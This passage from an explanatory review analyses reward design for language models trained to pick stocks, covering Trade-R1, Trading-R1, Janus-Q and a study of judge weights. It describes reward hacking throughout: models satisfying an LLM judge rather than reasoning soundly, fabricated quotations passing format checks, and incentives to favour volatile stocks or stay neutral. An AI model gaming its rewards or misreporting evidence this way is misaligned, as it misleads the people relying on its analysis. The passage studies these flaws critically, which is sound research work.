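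Even these standard errors are too small, because all five runs cover the same four months and so share the same market luck. Four months contain only about eight separate ten-day holding periods. A manager with an excellent information ratio of 1 would have an expected t-statistic of 0.58 after four months, by the earlier formula for track records.

The trained models also took more risk than the indexes. Their Sharpe ratios (the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility) were 3.0 to 3.1 in China and 1.5 to 2.0 in the US, compared with 3.3 and 2.4 for the indexes. Part of the high Chinese return may therefore have come simply from holding volatile shares in a rising market.

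Sun and colleagues trained models on returns alone and on both combinations of returns and the grade, but not on the grade alone. A model trained only on the grade might have matched the hybrids, in which case the returns would have contributed nothing.

### What the judge rewards

The same judge graded the models in training and in the test, so a score of 0.97 could mean sound reasoning or skill at satisfying this particular judge. Two of the results suggest the second. On Chinese stocks, the judge gave the untrained 8-billion-parameter model 0.90 but Claude 4 Sonnet only 0.54 and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.58. The small model is unlikely to reason so much better. More likely, arguments score higher when they stay close to the selected passages, and a stronger model loses points for using background knowledge that those passages don't contain.

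The scaled reward raised the reasoning grade from 0.90 to 0.97 on Chinese stocks but only from 0.77 to 0.78 on US stocks. A model that had learned to reason more carefully should have improved in both markets, although the change of language may have made that harder.

Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step to save computing time and acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to exploit the judge. In the experiments with biased judges described earlier, models sometimes began exploiting the judge only after several hundred steps.

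Even if nobody exploits the judge, it measures whether an argument agrees with the evidence, which doesn't guarantee that the argument is right. One news summary in the study reports that the earnings per share of the food company G. Willi-Food rose 570% in a year. An argument to buy the shares on that basis would state a true fact, draw a natural conclusion and fit the evidence, so it could score close to 1 on all three questions. But the price may already reflect that news, and none of the three scores measures whether the market has overlooked something. Similarly, *The Price of Thought* (2026) notes that a model can write a longer and more elaborate analysis and still make the same trade or a worse one.

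Public news can also lead a model to interpret its instructions too loosely. In an example output from *Trade-R1*, the model was supposed to look for distressed companies with new management. It wrote several times that the news mentioned no new managers at the companies it was considering, then reasoned that good earnings might be a sign of a turnaround and leaned towards buying those companies anyway.

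### A bonus for volatile stocks

At s = 1, the scaled reward has the side effect of rewarding the model more for choosing volatile stocks, even when they offer no higher return, because it counts gains 1.5 times and losses once. Suppose a stock is equally likely to beat the index by 5% or trail it by 5%. Its average excess return is zero, but its average reward is (7.5 − 5)/2 = 1.25. If the stock instead beats or trails the index by 10%, the average reward rises to 2.5.

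Both cases of the formula fit into one expression:

1.25 × r + (s − 0.75) × |r|,

where |r| is the size of the move regardless of direction. The second term is a bonus for volatility if the grade is above 0.75 and a penalty if it is below. A model with a perfect grade could give up a full percentage point of expected return to swap the 5% stock for the 10% one and be equally well rewarded. Trade-R1 uses standard GRPO, and dividing by the spread of scores reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. In a group of eight independent answers, half of each kind, about four-fifths of the advantage would remain.

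The reported drawdowns (the largest falls from a peak) are consistent with this incentive only in China, where the drawdown was 12.0% with the scaled reward and 10.9% with return-only training. Even there, something other than the volatility bonus may have caused the larger drawdown, because r + 2s gives no such bonus and also led to a drawdown of 12.0%. In the US, the drawdown was slightly smaller with the scaled reward than with return-only training (5.4% against 5.6%).

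The same expression casts doubt on the theoretical case for the scaled reward. Sun and colleagues argue that it suppresses noise, because a lucky gain with a grade of 0 counts only half, which cuts its variance to a quarter. But a loss with a grade of 0 counts double. If a stock is equally likely to gain or lose 5%, the rewards for the two results are 12.5 points apart whatever the grade, compared with 10 points for the raw return. Luck therefore moves the scaled reward 25% more than the raw return. The expected return also counts 25% more, so the scaled reward is no better at distinguishing skill from luck. The grade only adds a separate incentive to write arguments that the judge likes.

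### Trading-R1: rules instead of a judge

An earlier model with a confusingly similar name grades reasoning without a judge model. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trading-R1*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write an investment report on a single stock and end with one of five recommendations, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Training has three stages, each of which starts by imitating example reports and continues with reinforcement learning:

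1. Structure: the report earns full marks for having five to seven sections of analysis with headings, bullet points, bold text and tables.
2. Evidence: each bullet point should contain an opinion of 15 to 90 words, a quotation and a source.
3. Decision: the program compares the recommendation with a label based on price movements over 3, 7 and 15 days, adjusted for volatility.

Simple rules can check the first two stages consistently and with little computation, but they check only the form. The evidence reward requires text formatted as a quotation, and a false quotation earns the same points as a true one. For example, a sample report on Microsoft includes the false claim that the 50-day average price has risen above the 200-day average, a pattern that traders consider a good sign. The claim appears in a well-formed bullet point with a quotation and source, but the figures in that same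 bullet point are $388.54 for the 50-day average and $411.72 for the 200-day average.

A first version, Trading-R0, combined the format and outcome rewards from the start. It swung between satisfying the format rules and making noisy guesses about the market. Some reports had perfect headings and balanced sections but nonsensical analysis or none at all. Xiao and colleagues concluded that developers should introduce the rewards one after another instead of mixing them. They still list instability from the hybrid reward among the final model's limitations, and warn that too much reinforcement learning can erode the report structure the model learned earlier.

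The decision reward is also biased, because it favors optimistic recommendations when the model is uncertain. A correct recommendation earns 1 point, the right direction with the wrong strength earns 0.75, and other mistakes lose between 0.75 and 2.25 points. About 47% of the labels are "buy" or "strong buy", 38% are "hold" and 15% are "sell" or "strong sell", so a model with no useful information scores −0.06 on average by always recommending "buy" and −0.33 by always recommending "hold". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards buying, which they attribute to training on large companies during a rising market.

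It is also unclear what the labels measure. The paper describes them as based on future returns, but its pseudocode, if it follows the usual notation of the Python library pandas, calculates returns over the preceding days. If the team used the code as printed, the model received its decision reward for recognizing a trend that was already visible. The discrepancy may only be a mistake in the write-up.

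The test covered June to August 2024. The returns below are averages over five technology stocks and a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

| Model | Average return over three months |
|---|---|
| Trading-R1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% |
| Imitation only | 1.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.5% |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning did better than either alone, but the results include no error margins and no comparison with simply holding the shares. The test months also fall in the middle of the data, which run from January 2024 to May 2025. Xiao and colleagues excluded those months from training, but the model still learned from later ones. A 200-day average price from the autumn of 2024, for example, is calculated partly from that summer's prices.

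### Letting the outcome decide whether reasoning counts

*Janus-Q* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the other rewards depend on the market return, whereas Trade-R1 uses the reasoning grade to adjust the return. The model reads a news article about a Chinese company and predicts the type of event, the direction of the share price and the size of the move. If the price moves in the opposite direction to its prediction, the model gets a penalty and loses all its other rewards. Otherwise it also earns points for identifying the event type, making a trading profit and predicting the size of the move, plus a small reward for the form of its reasoning.

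Blocking the other rewards stops a model from making up for bad calls with good prose, but it makes the reward for reasoning depend on luck. If a stock has a 52% chance of rising, a careful argument for buying it receives its reasoning reward only about half the time. The model can avoid this risk by predicting "neutral", which never triggers the block. The penalty for a wrong direction is also larger than the reward for a right one. If it were 1.5 times as large, a call would need a 60% chance of being right to break even on direction alone, giving the model a strong incentive to stay neutral on most stocks.

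The check on event types is harder to game than a judge's grade. Six finance professionals defined the right answers in advance, so the model can't earn the points with persuasive writing. A wrong event type also reduces the credit for any profit, so a model gains less when it misreads the news but profits by luck. However, the check verifies only one step of the reasoning, and a model can classify an article correctly and still misjudge its effect on the price.

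In a test from November 2024 to February 2025, Janus-Q had a Sharpe ratio of 1.31. Removing any one of four parts of the reward lowered it to between 1.16 and 1.28. Over such a short period, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2, so these differences are very weak evidence that each part helps. Li and colleagues did not test the model without the small reasoning reward.

### Choosing how much the grade should count

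All these formulas need a weight for the grade, and a poor choice can undo the benefit. In *Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems*, Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman (2026) tested six weights in a system that forecasts the prices of 20 US stocks. Three judge models scored its decisions from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as how quickly it adapted to a more volatile market. Scores below 3 reduced the system's reward, which otherwise depended mainly on accuracy.

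| Weight of the judges' penalty | Average forecast error |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.61% |
| 0.05 | 0.60% |
| 0.15 | 0.54% |
| 0.30 | 0.63% |

With the highest weight, training became unstable and the forecasts ended up worse than before. Scores above 3 earn no extra reward, which is a useful safeguard because it removes the incentive to keep raising scores once decisions are acceptable. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the Sharpe ratio over the following 20 days, but the judges saw the system's recent forecasting accuracy, so they were not fully blind to outcomes. Before the judges were involved, the system supposedly predicted the direction of the next day's price correctly 71% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 52% that good models achieve for monthly returns, so the results need independent confirmation.

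The best weight depends on how much outcome data there is. The earlier comparison used outcome noise of s = 1, grading noise of t = 0.2 and a grader's bias of b = 0.1 (where s is not Trade-R1's grade). If both rewards measure the same quality on the same scale and their errors are unrelated, the combination with the smallest error gives the grade a weight of

error of outcomes ÷ (error of outcomes + error of grades),

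where each error is the expected squared error of the average.

| Cases | Error, outcomes only | Error, grades only | Best weight for the grade | Error, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 88% | 0.012 |
| 96 | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 50% | 0.0052 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0100 | 9% | 0.0009 |

A well-weighted hybrid is more accurate than outcomes or the grade alone at every stage, but the grade's weight has to fall as outcomes accumulate. If it stayed at 50%, the error after 1,000 cases would be 0.0028, almost three times that of outcomes alone, because the hybrid would still include a quarter of the grader's squared bias.

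The calculation doesn't apply directly to Trade-R1, because its weights stay fixed throughout training and its grade measures agreement with the evidence instead of expected return. A developer could relate the grade to expected return by checking how much more higher-graded trades have earned in the past, and setting the grade's value accordingly. In stock picking, however, that check would take years of results.
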